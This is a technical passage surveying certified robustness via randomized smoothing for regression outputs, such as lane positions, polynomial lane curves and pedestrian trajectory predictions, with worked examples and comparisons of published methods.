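|---|---|---|---|---|---|
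| Great Court | 760 | 0.05 | 5 m | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| King's College | 343 | 0.08 | 1 m | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| St. Mary Church | 530 | 0.10 | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.16 |

The ceiling comes from the sampling. The program estimated $p_A$ from 100 noisy copies at 75% confidence, so even if all 100 outputs were acceptable, the lower bound on $p_A$ would be only 0.986. It then took the trimmed average of 10 outputs with $\alpha = 0.35$. If the noise is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, an attack of size 0.16 can change one colour value of one pixel in a 480 by 854 image by 16% of the full range. For an attack of that size, the certificate in two of the three scenes allows the position to be off by 5 metres in each coordinate, more than the width of a lane.

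Trimming lowered the "certified median error" in all three scenes compared with the base model. In Great Court, the result roughly matched that of RS-Reg, which had needed a discount of 200%. For each image, this measure takes the error observed under a perturbation and adds 1.5 metres if the perturbation exceeds the certified radius. It isn't an upper bound on the error, because the true error beyond that radius could be any size.

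The images that received a weak certificate or none had poor lighting, an awkward perspective or something blocking the view. Every position estimate that fell off the camera's real path had a negative radius, meaning it had no guarantee. A lane detector would probably lose its certificate in similar conditions, such as glare or a truck hiding the markings.

### Using the variance and the gradient

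An acceptance region reduces each output to "inside" or "outside". Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, argue that this throws away useful information. They return to the plain average of the noisy outputs and measure how much those outputs vary. If $C$ is their variance and $t$ the largest shift in the average that the user tolerates, the certified radius is

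$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\log\left(1 + \frac{t^2}{C}\right)}.$$

This holds even for unbounded outputs, for which mean smoothing otherwise gives no finite bound, because a known variance limits how often extreme values occur and how extreme they are. The worst-case function with variance $C$ grows exponentially in the direction of the attack. Its value is nearly the same for most noisy copies and very large for a few, and the attack makes those few more common.

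The second version also measures $G$, the length of the smoothed model's gradient, which says how steeply the average changes as the image changes. A slope of $G$ accounts for $\sigma^2G^2$ of the variance, and only the remainder can behave in the exponential way. The largest possible shift is then

$$\Delta(R) = R\,G + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2 G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2},$$

and a numerical search finds the largest $R$ for which $\Delta(R) \le t$. Only the length of the gradient matters, which is fortunate, since estimating its direction in an image with hundreds of thousands of values would take far too many samples. A third version, for outputs with known limits, uses the average as well.

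Zhang and Frank tested the third version on MNIST handwritten digits, with a network that estimates each digit's rotation angle. They used 100 test images and a tolerance of 10 degrees. At the best noise level for each method, the mean certified radius was 0.210 with the gradient, 0.090 without it, and 0.120 for α-smoothing. The gradient method still worked at $\sigma = 0.75$, whereas α-smoothing certified nothing from $\sigma = 0.5$ up. For a pretrained network that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years, the mean radii were 2.152 with the gradient and 0.817 for α-smoothing.

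The comparison isn't quite equal, because the "success probability" of 0.9 used for both methods means something different for each. For α-smoothing it is $P$, the probability of an acceptable output under attack, and for the new method it is the statistical confidence in the estimates.

That confidence is also only approximate. The confidence in a percentile bound is exact for any sample size because it only requires counting outputs, but a variance depends on how large the rare outputs are, including those the sample missed. An output that occurs on one noisy copy in 10,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing among 5,000 samples, however large it is. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that they can't guarantee validity for a finite sample, though they report that the approximation is accurate from about 10,000 samples.

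Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed MNIST model directly. For 82 of the 100 images, the search found an attack that moved the angle by more than the tolerance. These attacks were, on average, 3.4 times the size of the certified radius, but two were inside it, one at 39% of the radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and two failures in 100 are fewer than their confidence level allows. That rate is still far above the one-in-100,000 failure rate that Chiang and colleagues set for each bound.

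### One lane position under four certificates

This example uses a lane position in one image row. The noise level is $\sigma = 0.25$, the outputs on noisy copies have a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and the tolerance is 10 pixels. We assume that the outputs are normally distributed and that there is no sampling error.

| Certificate | What it uses | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Variance only | $C = 25$ | 0.32 |
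| Acceptance region, with the median as the trimmed average | 95.4% of outputs within 10 pixels | 0.42 |
| Percentile lemma of median smoothing | 97.7% of outputs below the upper limit, and the same share above the lower limit | 0.50 |
| Variance and gradient | $C = 25$, $G = 20$ pixels per unit of attack | 0.50 |

The variance gives the smallest radius because it contains the least information about the outputs. Outputs with a standard deviation of 5 pixels could follow a bell curve, but a few could also lie very far from the rest, and the bound has to cover the worst case. The percentile lemma uses the observed positions, which rule that case out.

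The acceptance region gives a result between the two because it counts left and right misses together. The median leaves the region only if more than half of the outputs miss on the same side, so it is enough to check each side separately, as the percentile lemma does.

The last row assumes that the detector responds linearly to the image, so the gradient explains all of the variance. If the gradient is zero instead, the radius is 0.35. Using the gradient never makes the bound worse than using the variance alone, but at one intermediate gradient, about 63% of the maximum in this example, it doesn't improve it either.

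Median smoothing can give a weaker guarantee than averaging when a detector's output switches between two lines. Suppose the detector returns the same position for four copies in five, and a position 12.5 pixels to the right for the fifth, perhaps because it picks up a tar seam. The standard deviation is again 5 pixels, so the variance bound still gives a radius of 0.32 for the average. But the median jumps the full 12.5 pixels once half the copies return the seam's position, and the lemma can rule this out only up to a radius of 0.21. The average shifts gradually as more copies return the seam's position, so it stays within tolerance up to a larger radius, although it may then lie between the two lines.

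### What the guarantee is centred on

Zhang and Frank raise a more basic objection to RS-Reg and α-smoothing. Both methods centre the acceptance region on the base model's output for the clean image, but the deployed system uses the smoothed model. A guarantee that the smoothed output stays near the base model's output is therefore of little help. Zhang and Frank add that moving the centre to the smoothed output invalidates the proof.

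The objection doesn't apply to median smoothing. Both limits in the percentile lemma come from the noisy outputs and don't depend on the base model's answer for the clean image, so the smoothed median always lies between the limits. Zhang and Frank don't include median smoothing among their baselines. They describe the method of Chiang and colleagues as a reduction to classification that divides the output into discrete values. That description fits the yes-or-no threshold in the method's proof but not the coordinates the method returns.

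Their second point also seems too strong. The proof for acceptance regions works for any region fixed in advance. A program could use one batch of noisy copies to find the smoothed position, centre the region there, and then estimate $p_A$ from a fresh batch. The statistics break only if the program uses the same samples for both steps. For lanes, using separate batches would need some extra passes through the network but no new mathematics.

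### Bounds on a predicted path

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applies both mean and median smoothing to networks that predict where people near a self-driving car will walk. The network takes a person's last 9 positions (18 numbers) and predicts the next 12 (24 numbers). The method adds noise to the observed positions, cleans each noisy copy with a simple filter, and takes the median of each predicted coordinate across the copies. Mean smoothing requires bounded outputs, so for the mean the method clips each coordinate to the range of predictions seen on the training data.

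They certified against attacks of ℓ2 size 0.1 metres, with noise between 0.08 and 0.4 and 100 noisy copies. An attack of that size can shift one coordinate by 10 centimetres or all 18 by about 2.4 centimetres each. The table shows the error in metres at the last predicted point.

| Predictor | Error before smoothing | Error after smoothing | Certified worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
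| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, much less than the third that YOLOv3 lost, perhaps because a few centimetres of noise damage a short list of positions much less than heavy noise damages a photograph. The bounds are still wide. With noise levels chosen so that each model's error was 1.21 metres, the last point could move by up to 0.76 metres for AutoBot, 0.77 for EqMotion and 1.1 for D-Pool, which is at least seven times the size of the 10-centimetre attack. The mean gave much wider bounds than the median. At an error of 1.2 metres, the filter narrowed EqMotion's bound from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

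More noise narrowed the bounds but increased the error. EqMotion, the most accurate predictor, had the worst certified error. Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern among object detectors.

The lemma holds for each coordinate under every permitted attack, so the whole path stays inside a tube formed by the 12 boxes around its points. The same kind of tube would bound a lane line. However, the tube only loosely constrains the path's shape, because the points can shift in different directions within it.

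Two details weaken the guarantee. First, the published algorithm sets the bounds at percentiles of the 100 outputs and takes no confidence level as input. At the lowest noise level, the upper bound is the 89th percentile, but to be 99.9% sure of covering the true 89th percentile, one would have to take the 99th of the 100 sorted values. Second, for predictors that return several possible paths, the certificate covers whichever path is closest to what the person actually did, which researchers can identify in a recorded dataset but a car can't identify on the road. A lane detector with several candidate lines would have the same problem.

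### A defence tested by attack

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (March 2026), Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues measure how well smoothed predictors withstand one kind of attack, but they provide no certificates. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied randomized smoothing to trajectory prediction before, which overlooks the work of Bahari and colleagues.

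The attacker is another vehicle that changes its driving to mislead the prediction, while staying within 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre of its original path. The defence averages 20 noisy runs. It adds noise either to the observed positions or to control inputs such as acceleration. Adding it to the control inputs keeps the noisy paths physically plausible. The noise levels correspond to position errors of 0.25 to 1 metre.

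The largest gains came on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts filmed by drones. The predictor Trajectron++ had an average error of 0.116 metres there, and an attack limited to 0.25 metres raised it to 4.989. With position noise of 0.25 metres, the error under attack fell to 1.405, but the error without an attack nearly tripled to 0.341. Training the network with noise on the controls lowered the error under attack to 0.487, with an error of 0.376 without an attack.

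Control noise at the highest level, without retraining, raised Trajectron++'s error under attack to 10.604 metres, twice its error with no defence. The predictor ADAPT, however, did best with control noise, and its clean accuracy hardly changed or improved slightly.

Schumann and colleagues don't describe an attack that averages over the smoothing noise, which is what an attacker who knew about the defence would try. With 20 samples, noise of 0.25 metres and 99.9% confidence, median smoothing could have given a finite bound only for attacks up to 0.14 metres, smaller than any they tested. They leave to future work whether the guarantees of α-smoothing are tight enough to be useful here.

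### Fewer passes, weaker guarantees

All of these methods need fewer runs than the 2,000 per image that Chiang and colleagues used, or use looser statistics. Bahari and colleagues' method took less than 0.1 seconds per prediction on one graphics card, but their network takes 18 numbers as input instead of an image.

Current work on images tries to avoid most of the sampling. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate for classifiers with a test that needs little compute, such as checking whether the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of the image exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a separate set of images to limit how often the test accepts a label that an attack has flipped. Averaged over future images, this happens in at most a chosen share of cases, such as 5%.

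On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, full smoothing used 50 passes to choose each image's label and 1,950 to certify it, and certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14. The one-pass test replaced those 1,950 passes with one, reducing the total from 2,000 to 51, and certified 56%. A mixed version, which runs the full certificate only on images that the one-pass test fails to certify, certified 72% but still needed 829 passes per image on average.

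*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also deals with classifiers and aims to remove the need to train the base model on noisy images.

The quick test doesn't guarantee the result for an individual image, as an ordinary certificate does with a small chance of sampling error. Its 5% failure rate is an average over all frames, and the failures may be concentrated on wet roads or worn markings. The figure also assumes that future images come from the same mix as those used to set the threshold. An attacker deciding where to put a patch on the road would naturally choose a place where the test fails.

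## Bounding lane position row by row in a row-anchor detector

Object detectors return boxes in varying numbers and orders, so Chiang and colleagues had to sort and bin the boxes before applying median smoothing. A row-anchor detector needs much less preparation because it returns the same number of positions in the same order for every image. *Ultra Fast Structure-aware Deep Lane Detection* (Qin, Wang and Li, 2020) introduced one such detector, Ultra Fast Lane Detection (UFLD). Nobody appears to have published a certificate for UFLD, but one follows easily from the percentile lemma.

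### What UFLD returns

For each image, UFLD returns an array of $C \times h \times (w+1)$ scores, where $C$ is the number of lane slots, $h$ the number of rows and $w$ the number of cells across each row. The extra cell stands for "no line in this row". For TuSimple's 1,280 × 720-pixel images, Qin and colleagues use 100 cells per row and 56 rows, spaced 10 pixels apart from row 160 to row 710. Each cell is 12.8 pixels wide, so a one-cell shift is within TuSimple's 20-pixel tolerance but a two-cell shift exceeds it.

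Every score depends on the whole image, so the network can use the other lines and the shape of the road to place a line hidden behind a truck. A change anywhere in the image could also move the line in any row.

There are two ways to turn the scores $P_{i,j,k}$ for lane $i$ and row $j$ into a position. One takes the most likely cell, and the other takes the expectation over cells:

$$\text{Loc}_{i,j} = \underset{1 \le k \le w}{\arg\max}\; P_{i,j,k} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{Loc}_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{w} k \cdot \text{Prob}_{i,j,k}.$$

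Here $\text{Prob}$ is the softmax of the scores, which rescales them into probabilities that add up to 1. Both formulas leave out the "no line" cell. On TuSimple they are almost equally accurate, at 95.77% for the most likely cell and 95.87% for the expectation.

The gap is wider on CULane, a harder dataset that includes city streets. In *Ultra Fast Deep Lane Detection with Hybrid Anchor Driven Ordinal Classification*, Qin, Zhang and Li (2022) report an F1 score of 67.24 for a plain classifier that takes the most likely cell, and 74.70 for their full method, which takes the expectation and adds a matching training loss. Without that loss, the score was still 74.18, so most of the gain probably came from using the expectation.

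Noise can move the most likely cell much further than it moves the expectation. Suppose the network gives a lane marking at cell 40 a probability of 0.55 and a tar seam at cell 55 a probability of 0.45, and a little noise swaps the probabilities. The most likely cell jumps by 15 cells, or 192 pixels. The expectation moves from 46.75 to 48.25, or 19 pixels, but both values lie on empty road between the marking and the seam, 86 pixels from the nearer of the two. The expectation would therefore get a narrow band around a wrong position, while the most likely cell would get a wide band that reflects the ambiguity. Averaging only over the cells next to the most likely one would keep the expectation's finer resolution without mixing the marking with the seam.

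### From noisy copies to a band

The certificate takes four steps.

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the image $n$ times and run UFLD on each noisy copy.
2. For each copy, lane and row, record the position. If the "no line" cell has the highest score, record infinity instead.
3. For each lane and row, sort the $n$ recorded values and report the middle one.
4. Take one value from further down the sorted list and one from further up as the lower and upper ends of the certified band.

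The places used in step 4 depend only on the number of copies, the confidence level and the ratio of attack size to noise, so they are the same for every row. With 2,000 copies and $\varepsilon/\sigma = 1.44$, the setting used by Chiang and colleagues, they are roughly the 100th and the 1,900th. All rows and lanes share one batch of copies, so a detector with 56 rows needs no more runs than one with 18.

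The noise has to go on the image rather than on the features extracted from it. With noise on the features, the lemma would cover changes to the features, and nobody knows how far an attack of a given size on the pixels can move those. The features therefore have to be extracted again for each of the 2,000 noise samples. This is slow because, in the 2022 version of UFLD, scoring the cells takes less than 5% of the running time and feature extraction takes nearly all the rest.

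Lines closer to horizontal in the image get wider bands. If noise moves a line by $d$ pixels at right angles to itself, the point where it crosses a row moves by $d/\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the line and the row. The factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 3.9 at 15 degrees. Qin and colleagues noticed that this effect also causes ordinary detection errors. Their 2022 version keeps rows for the two lines beside the car's own lane and uses preset image columns for the flatter lines further out. This raised the F1 score on CULane from 66.09 with rows alone to 74.70. The certificate works the same way on columns, except that the bands are vertical.

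### When the detector finds no line

Recording "no line" as infinity puts all the empty copies at the top of the sorted list. With 2,000 copies, the upper bound is finite if at most about 100 are empty. If more are empty, the upper bound is infinite, as with missing boxes, and an attack might be able to erase the line from that row. If more than half are empty, the median is also infinite and the smoothed detector reports no line. If all but about 100 are empty, the lower bound is infinite too, which certifies that no attack of the given size can make a line appear there.

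Infinite bounds are likely where markings are faint. They are also likely near the far end of a line, because noise changes the row where the detected line stops. Losing the farthest rows does little harm to steering.

Recording a missing detection as infinity also biases the reported position to the right. Suppose that out of 20 copies, 9 find the lane marking at cell 48, 3 pick a seam at cell 60 and 8 find nothing. The tenth value in the sorted list is 60, so the smoothed detector reports the seam, although three times as many copies found the marking. Using minus infinity would give 48 here, but it would bias positions to the left in the same way.

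Smoothing existence and position separately avoids the bias. UFLD's position formulas leave out the "no line" cell, so they give a position for every copy, and the band is always finite. A separate yes-or-no vote certifies whether the line exists. But the network isn't trained to place a line on an empty row, so the extra positions may be scattered and widen the band.

The 2022 version already outputs existence separately, but it marks missing points with the position $-1$. A program that sorted these positions as ordinary numbers would treat every missing point as a line at the left edge of the image.

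### Certifying each row by vote

One could also certify each row by vote, as researchers do for the pixels of a mask. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure. A majority vote over a small batch of noisy copies selects a class, and a larger batch gives a lower bound on that class's share of the votes. If the bound is high enough, the smoothed model returns the class. Otherwise it abstains. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states the guarantee that, at the chosen confidence, no change within the certified radius can alter a returned class.

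For lane rows, the classes are the cells. At $\varepsilon/\sigma = 1.44$, the winning cell needs a true vote share of at least 92.5%, which requires about 95% of the votes from 2,000 sampled copies. If a line is on the border between cells 42 and 43, the votes might split evenly between them. Voting would then give no certificate, even though the positions from all copies are within one cell of each other, while the median's band would run from 42 to 43.

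An abstention gives no limit on how far the answer could move. Larger cells would make agreement more common, but 25 cells across a TuSimple image would each be 51 pixels wide, so even a certified cell wouldn't place the line within 20 pixels.

Anything the vote can prove also follows from the median's band. If nearly all copies give the same cell, both ends of the band fall on that cell. The band can have zero width even when the vote fails, because the vote counts the copies that give other cells on both sides together, while each end of the band depends on only one side.

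### All rows at once

As with predicted paths, the bands hold at every row at once, even if the attacker picks the change that most damages the line as a whole, so together they form a corridor that contains the whole line. A separate calculation is needed to find how much the line can tilt or bend inside the corridor.

The sampling errors do add up, as they did over the ten bounds of a box, and sharing the same noisy copies among all rows doesn't change that limit. For 4 lanes with 18 rows each (the 2022 version's number of rows on CULane) and a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ per end, the total is at most

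$$4 \times 18 \times 2 \times 10^{-5} = 0.00144.$$

This limit applies to one image. At 20 images a second, it would allow an image with an invalid bound every 35 seconds on average. Reducing the limit to $10^{-5}$ per image would increase that interval to about 83 minutes. Each end of the band could then fail with probability at most $7 \times 10^{-8}$. With 2,000 copies, this moves the ends only about ten places further out in the sorted list.

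*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) names this multiple-testing problem as one of two key challenges in certifying masks. Row-anchor detectors have far fewer outputs to test. Four lanes with 18 rows each give 72 positions, compared with 512,000 pixels in a 320 by 1,600 mask.

### A small worked example

The table uses invented outputs for one lane line, five rows and 20 noisy copies of the image, with UFLD reporting the most likely of 100 cells in each row. The attack size is half the noise level, for instance $\varepsilon = 0.125$ with $\sigma = 0.25$. The binomial formula for median smoothing then gives the second-lowest and second-highest of the 20 values as valid bounds, each with 99.4% confidence. A vote at the same confidence needs 19 of the 20 copies to agree.

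| Row | Cells chosen by the 20 copies | Reported cell | Certified band | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the car) | 42 in all 20 | 42 | 42 to 42 | Certified |
| 2 | 44 in 3, 45 in 13, 46 in 4 | 45 | 44 to 46 | Abstains |
| 3 | 48 in 14, 60 in 6 | 48 | 48 to 60 | Abstains |
| 4 | 51 in 17, 52 in 2, no line in 1 | 51 | 51 to 52 | Abstains |
| 5 | 53 in 4, 54 in 13, no line in 3 | 54 | 53 to infinity | Abstains |

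In row 3, six copies put the line on a second marking 12 cells to the right, perhaps an old line that was not completely removed. This widens the band to 12 cells, or 154 pixels. With only one such copy, the band would have had zero width, but two would have been enough to widen it to 12 cells. No copy put the line in a cell between 49 and 59, so a successful attack would probably make it jump from one marking to the other rather than move gradually between them.

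Row 4 tolerates its single missed detection, but the three misses in row 5 make the upper bound infinite.

If the true line runs through the reported cells, the bands keep rows 1, 2 and 4 within TuSimple's 20-pixel threshold. The certified accuracy is therefore 60%, compared with 20% for the vote. The five bands have ten ends, so all five hold simultaneously with at least 93.8% confidence.

Because each row has its own median, the reported line can also switch markings partway along. If 6 copies choose the second marking in row 3 and 11 choose it in the next row, the reported line jumps sideways between the two rows, even if no single copy contained that jump. UFLD's training penalises sharp bends and differences between neighbouring rows, but nothing enforces smoothness when the network is in use. Feng, Lan and colleagues (2023) warn in *ElasticLaneNet* that detectors of this kind can pick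 wrong or uneven points even without an attack, especially on sharp turns and forks.

### Keeping track of which line is which

The bands are meaningful only if each slot refers to the same line in every noisy copy. This usually holds in UFLD because each slot has a fixed role, such as the left line of the car's own lane. It can fail during a lane change, when the line passing under the car could count as either the left or the right line of its lane. If the noise switches that line between two slots, both slots get wide bands.

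Feng and colleagues instead put the lines in order before training and leave the empty slots at the end. Missing the first line then moves every later line up by one slot.

Sato and Chen describe a detector that misses the left line of the car's lane but finds the left line of the next lane to the left. The accuracy score is the same as if it had missed the outer line instead, but the steering software may treat the outer line as the inner one and let the car drift left.

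The problem is worse in line-anchor detectors, which Liu and colleagues describe as adaptations of object detectors that use lines in place of regions. Noise may make the detector select candidate 18 instead of candidate 17, even though the two trace nearly the same line. A list of candidates by number would then show one line vanishing and another appearing. In keypoint detectors, noise can regroup the points so that two lines swap some of them.

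Converting these outputs to the row-anchor format solves much of the problem. For each noisy copy, the program takes the detector's final lines, computes where each one crosses a fixed set of rows, and sorts the crossings in each row from left to right. The certificate remains valid with these steps added, just as it does when a denoiser runs before the detector.

If candidate 18 replaces candidate 17, the crossings barely change. If two lines exchange keypoints, each row still has nearly the same set of crossings, so the sorted list barely changes. Sorting doesn't amplify errors either, because if no crossing in a row moves by more than $b$ pixels and none appears or disappears, no entry in the sorted list moves by more than $b$.

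Missed lines can still loosen the bounds, by an amount that depends on how the program numbers the lines. Suppose four lines cross a row at pixels 200, 520, 760 and 1,080, and the detector misses the first one in 10% of the copies. If the program counts from the left edge, the second slot holds 760 instead of 520 in those copies. In the 2,000-copy setting, that is enough to raise the slot's upper bound by 240 pixels. Counting outwards from the image centre at pixel 640 avoids this, because the nearest line on the left is at 520 whether or not the detector finds the one at 200.

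If the detector misses the line at 520, the line at 200 takes its place and the lower bound jumps outwards. Sato and Chen warn about this mistake, so the certificate should allow for it. Counting from the centre works best close to the car, because on a bend all the lines may be on one side of the image in the far rows. In those rows, the program can instead follow each line up from the bottom of the image, but then it depends on the detector's grouping again.

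### The closest published experiment

Recent work on certifying related outputs still concentrates on masks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, bounds measures such as pixel accuracy under attack for street scenes. It uses networks designed to limit how much their output changes when the image changes.

Bond and Lingg (2022) of General Motors ran the closest experiment on lane images in *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*. They tested a network that marks the pixels of each lane line in TuSimple images, and compared its output on noisy copies with its output on the clean image. They used symmetric best dice, which matches detected and labelled regions and measures their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

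A noisy output counts as equivalent if its score is more than 90% of the clean output's score. In one example, the clean output scores 0.674, so the threshold is about 0.607. A copy with noise of 0.2 scores 0.661 and passes, while one with noise of 0.3 scores 0.573 and fails.

Bond and Lingg's method counts how many of 160 noisy copies of an image give an equivalent output, then computes a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true share with 95% confidence. If $\underline{p}$ exceeds one half, it returns the radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. For any altered image within that radius, at least half of the noisy copies still give an equivalent output. They call this probabilistic local equivalence. It is the acceptance-region certificate with $P = 0.5$ from RS-Reg, which was published two years earlier.

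The guarantee doesn't limit how far a line can move. The score is an average over regions, and an image with three lines has four regions because the background counts as one. If the clean score is 0.85, one line can lose about a third of its overlap with the true line while everything else stays the same, and the output still counts as equivalent. The certificate also describes the network's outputs on noisy copies but doesn't combine them into a line that a car could follow.

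The certified radii are small. Pixel values in the experiment ran from −1 to 1, so the noise level of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Even when all 160 samples agree, the radius is only about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Bond and Lingg used the certificate mainly to compare training methods. They trained one network normally, a second on attacked images with a fast method called FBF, and a third with FBF plus TRADES, a loss that rewards similar outputs on clean and attacked images. The table shows the scores on 363 test images.

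| Training | Overlap score, clean | Overlap score, attacked | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 0.21 | 7.3 |
| FBF | 0.84 | 0.76 | 27.0 |
| FBF and TRADES | 0.85 | 0.76 | 22.8 |

The attack usually made the standard network label the whole image as a single lane line. Training on attacked images prevented most of the damage without lowering the clean score, though Bond and Lingg suspect this had to do with training a large network on only 3,082 images. Both networks trained on attacked images also ranked above the standard one under the certificate, and the one trained with TRADES ranked highest.

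The attack could change every colour value by up to 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives an ℓ2 norm of about 26 over the whole image. This is about 250 times the largest radius the certificate could return, so the certificate does not guarantee the good scores under attack.

Bond and Lingg's framework accepts any score, so it could certify lane position with a different one. The score would be 1 if the line is within 20 pixels of a preselected reference line at every row, and 0 otherwise. If more than half of the noisy copies of an attacked image score 1, then at each row more than half of the positions are within 20 pixels of the reference, and so is their median. One test would cover the whole line, instead of two bounds for every row.

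But under the single test, one bad row would make a copy count as bad for the whole line. Suppose noise spoils row 5 in 4% of the copies and row 30 in a different 4%. At $\varepsilon/\sigma = 1.44$, the row-by-row bands can tolerate both, because each row can have up to 7.5% bad copies on either side, or about 5% after allowing for sampling error. The single test would fail because 8% of the copies would count as bad.

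## Bounding the curve and its curvature in a polynomial detector

A certificate can directly bound the positions that a row-anchor detector returns. A polynomial detector instead returns coefficients, which a program has to convert to positions before a car can steer by them. Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues (2020) trained such a detector, *PolyLaneNet*, which returns a cubic for each line.

A certificate for this detector could bound each coefficient, the line's position at a few chosen distances, or a quantity derived from the line, such as its curvature. All three can use the same noisy copies of the image and the same percentile lemma, but the resulting bounds differ greatly.

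### Intervals for the coefficients

The arithmetic is easiest on the road surface, with the sideways position $x$ and the distance ahead $z$ both in metres:

$$x(z) = c_0 + c_1 z + c_2 z^2 + c_3 z^3.$$

If a certificate guarantees that each coefficient $c_k$ is within $b_k$ of its reported value, the position at distance $z$ is within $b_0 + b_1 z + b_2 z^2 + b_3 z^3$ of the reported line. The table shows each term's contribution in metres for the illustrative values $b_0 = 0.05$, $b_1 = 0.005$, $b_2 = 0.0002$ and $b_3 = 0.000005$.

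| Distance | Constant | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.005 | ±0.125 |
| 30 m | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.135 | ±0.515 |
| 50 m | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.625 | ±1.425 |

The cubic coefficient has by far the narrowest interval, yet it contributes the most at 50 metres.

These totals are the true worst case only if an attacker can push all four coefficients to the ends of their intervals at once, in the same direction. This is unlikely in a trained detector. PolyLaneNet's training compares the curve's horizontal positions with the labelled points, not the coefficients themselves, so two sets of coefficients that trace nearly the same line score about equally well. When noise raises one coefficient, the others tend to compensate, and separate intervals lose that information.

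Suppose the lines fitted to the noisy copies are all straight and pass through the same point 20 metres ahead, with slopes that vary by up to 0.005 either way. The constant term, which is the line's position level with the car, then varies by up to 0.1 metres either way. Separate intervals for the slope and constant term together allow an error of 0.2 metres at 20 metres, where the lines don't vary at all. At 30 metres they allow 0.25 metres, although the lines vary by only 0.05 metres either way.

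Measuring distances from the 20-metre point instead of from the car would remove all the loss in this example, because the constant term would be the same in every copy. So the width of the band depends partly on where the axis starts. PolyLaneNet's polynomials take the image row as input. If rows are counted from the top of the image, as is usual, the intervals give the widest band at the bottom, right in front of the car.

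For a cubic, the loss can be far larger. Four positions determine a cubic, so suppose the positions at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres can each vary independently by 5 centimetres. The coefficients can then vary by 0.05, 0.033, 0.003 and 0.000067. Putting these intervals back into the formula gives a bound of 5.55 metres at 30 metres, which is 111 times the actual variation of 5 centimetres.

### Smoothing the position itself

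The percentile lemma of Chiang and colleagues applies to any single number that a program computes from the image, including the line's position at 30 metres. For each noisy copy, the program runs PolyLaneNet, projects the curve onto the road using the same camera geometry every time, and records this position. It then sorts the recorded values and bounds their median as before.

Errors in the coefficients now cancel within each copy, before sorting. In the example with the pivoting lines, the band at 30 metres is at most ±0.05 metres instead of ±0.25.

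Positions also help when noise makes PolyLaneNet find an extra line, which shifts the others to new slots. Coefficients have no natural order, but a program can re-sort positions outwards from the centre, as it can with row crossings.

If the coefficients follow a joint normal distribution, smoothing the position directly never gives a wider band than combining the coefficient intervals, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. If the four illustrative intervals came from independent normal errors, the band at 30 metres would shrink from ±0.515 to ±0.275 metres.

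With other distributions, direct smoothing can do worse. For example, when $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is again 1.44, the limits are roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the constant term is 0.5 metres too high in 4% of the copies, and the slope is too steep by 0.02 in a different 4%, which adds 0.6 metres at 30 metres. The copies otherwise agree. Each coefficient's interval excludes its 4% of outliers and has zero width. But the position at 30 metres is wrong in 8% of the copies, so its upper limit rises by 0.5 metres.

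The overlap of the two bands is not a valid bound, because the bands belong to different predictors. One predictor outputs the median position, and the other outputs the position of a curve built from median coefficients.

### When the numbers don't form one curve

Smoothing each number separately has a side effect. Suppose a detector returns three different curves, each for a third of the noisy copies. The table gives made-up positions for these curves, in metres.

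| Output | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 30 m | Second derivative (per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Curve B | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Curve C | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Median of each column | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

The smoothed positions lie on a straight line, while the smoothed second derivative describes a bend with a radius of 333 metres. Both certificates are valid, but a controller that uses both numbers gets contradictory inputs.

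One remedy is to smooth only the positions at four distances and define the reported line as the cubic through the four medians. The program then computes everything else from that cubic. If the certificate bounds the positions at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres to ±0.05 metres, the cubic stays within about 0.08 metres between those points. Beyond the last point the bound grows quickly, to 0.75 metres at 40 metres and 2.45 metres at 50. The four distances should therefore span the whole stretch of road that the controller uses.

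### Bézier curves

Bézier detectors avoid much of the trouble with coefficients. In BézierLaneNet, which Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022) presented in *Rethinking Efficient Lane Detection via Curve Modeling*, the network returns four control points $P_0$ to $P_3$ in the image, and the line consists of the points

$$B(t) = (1-t)^3 P_0 + 3t(1-t)^2 P_1 + 3t^2(1-t) P_2 + t^3 P_3, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

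The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, so every point on the line is a weighted average of the control points. If no control point can move sideways by more than 5 pixels, no point $B(t)$ can either.

Control points can also move vertically, which changes where a slanted line crosses a given row. For a line at 45 degrees, moving the points 5 pixels horizontally and 5 pixels vertically can shift the crossing by about 10 pixels.

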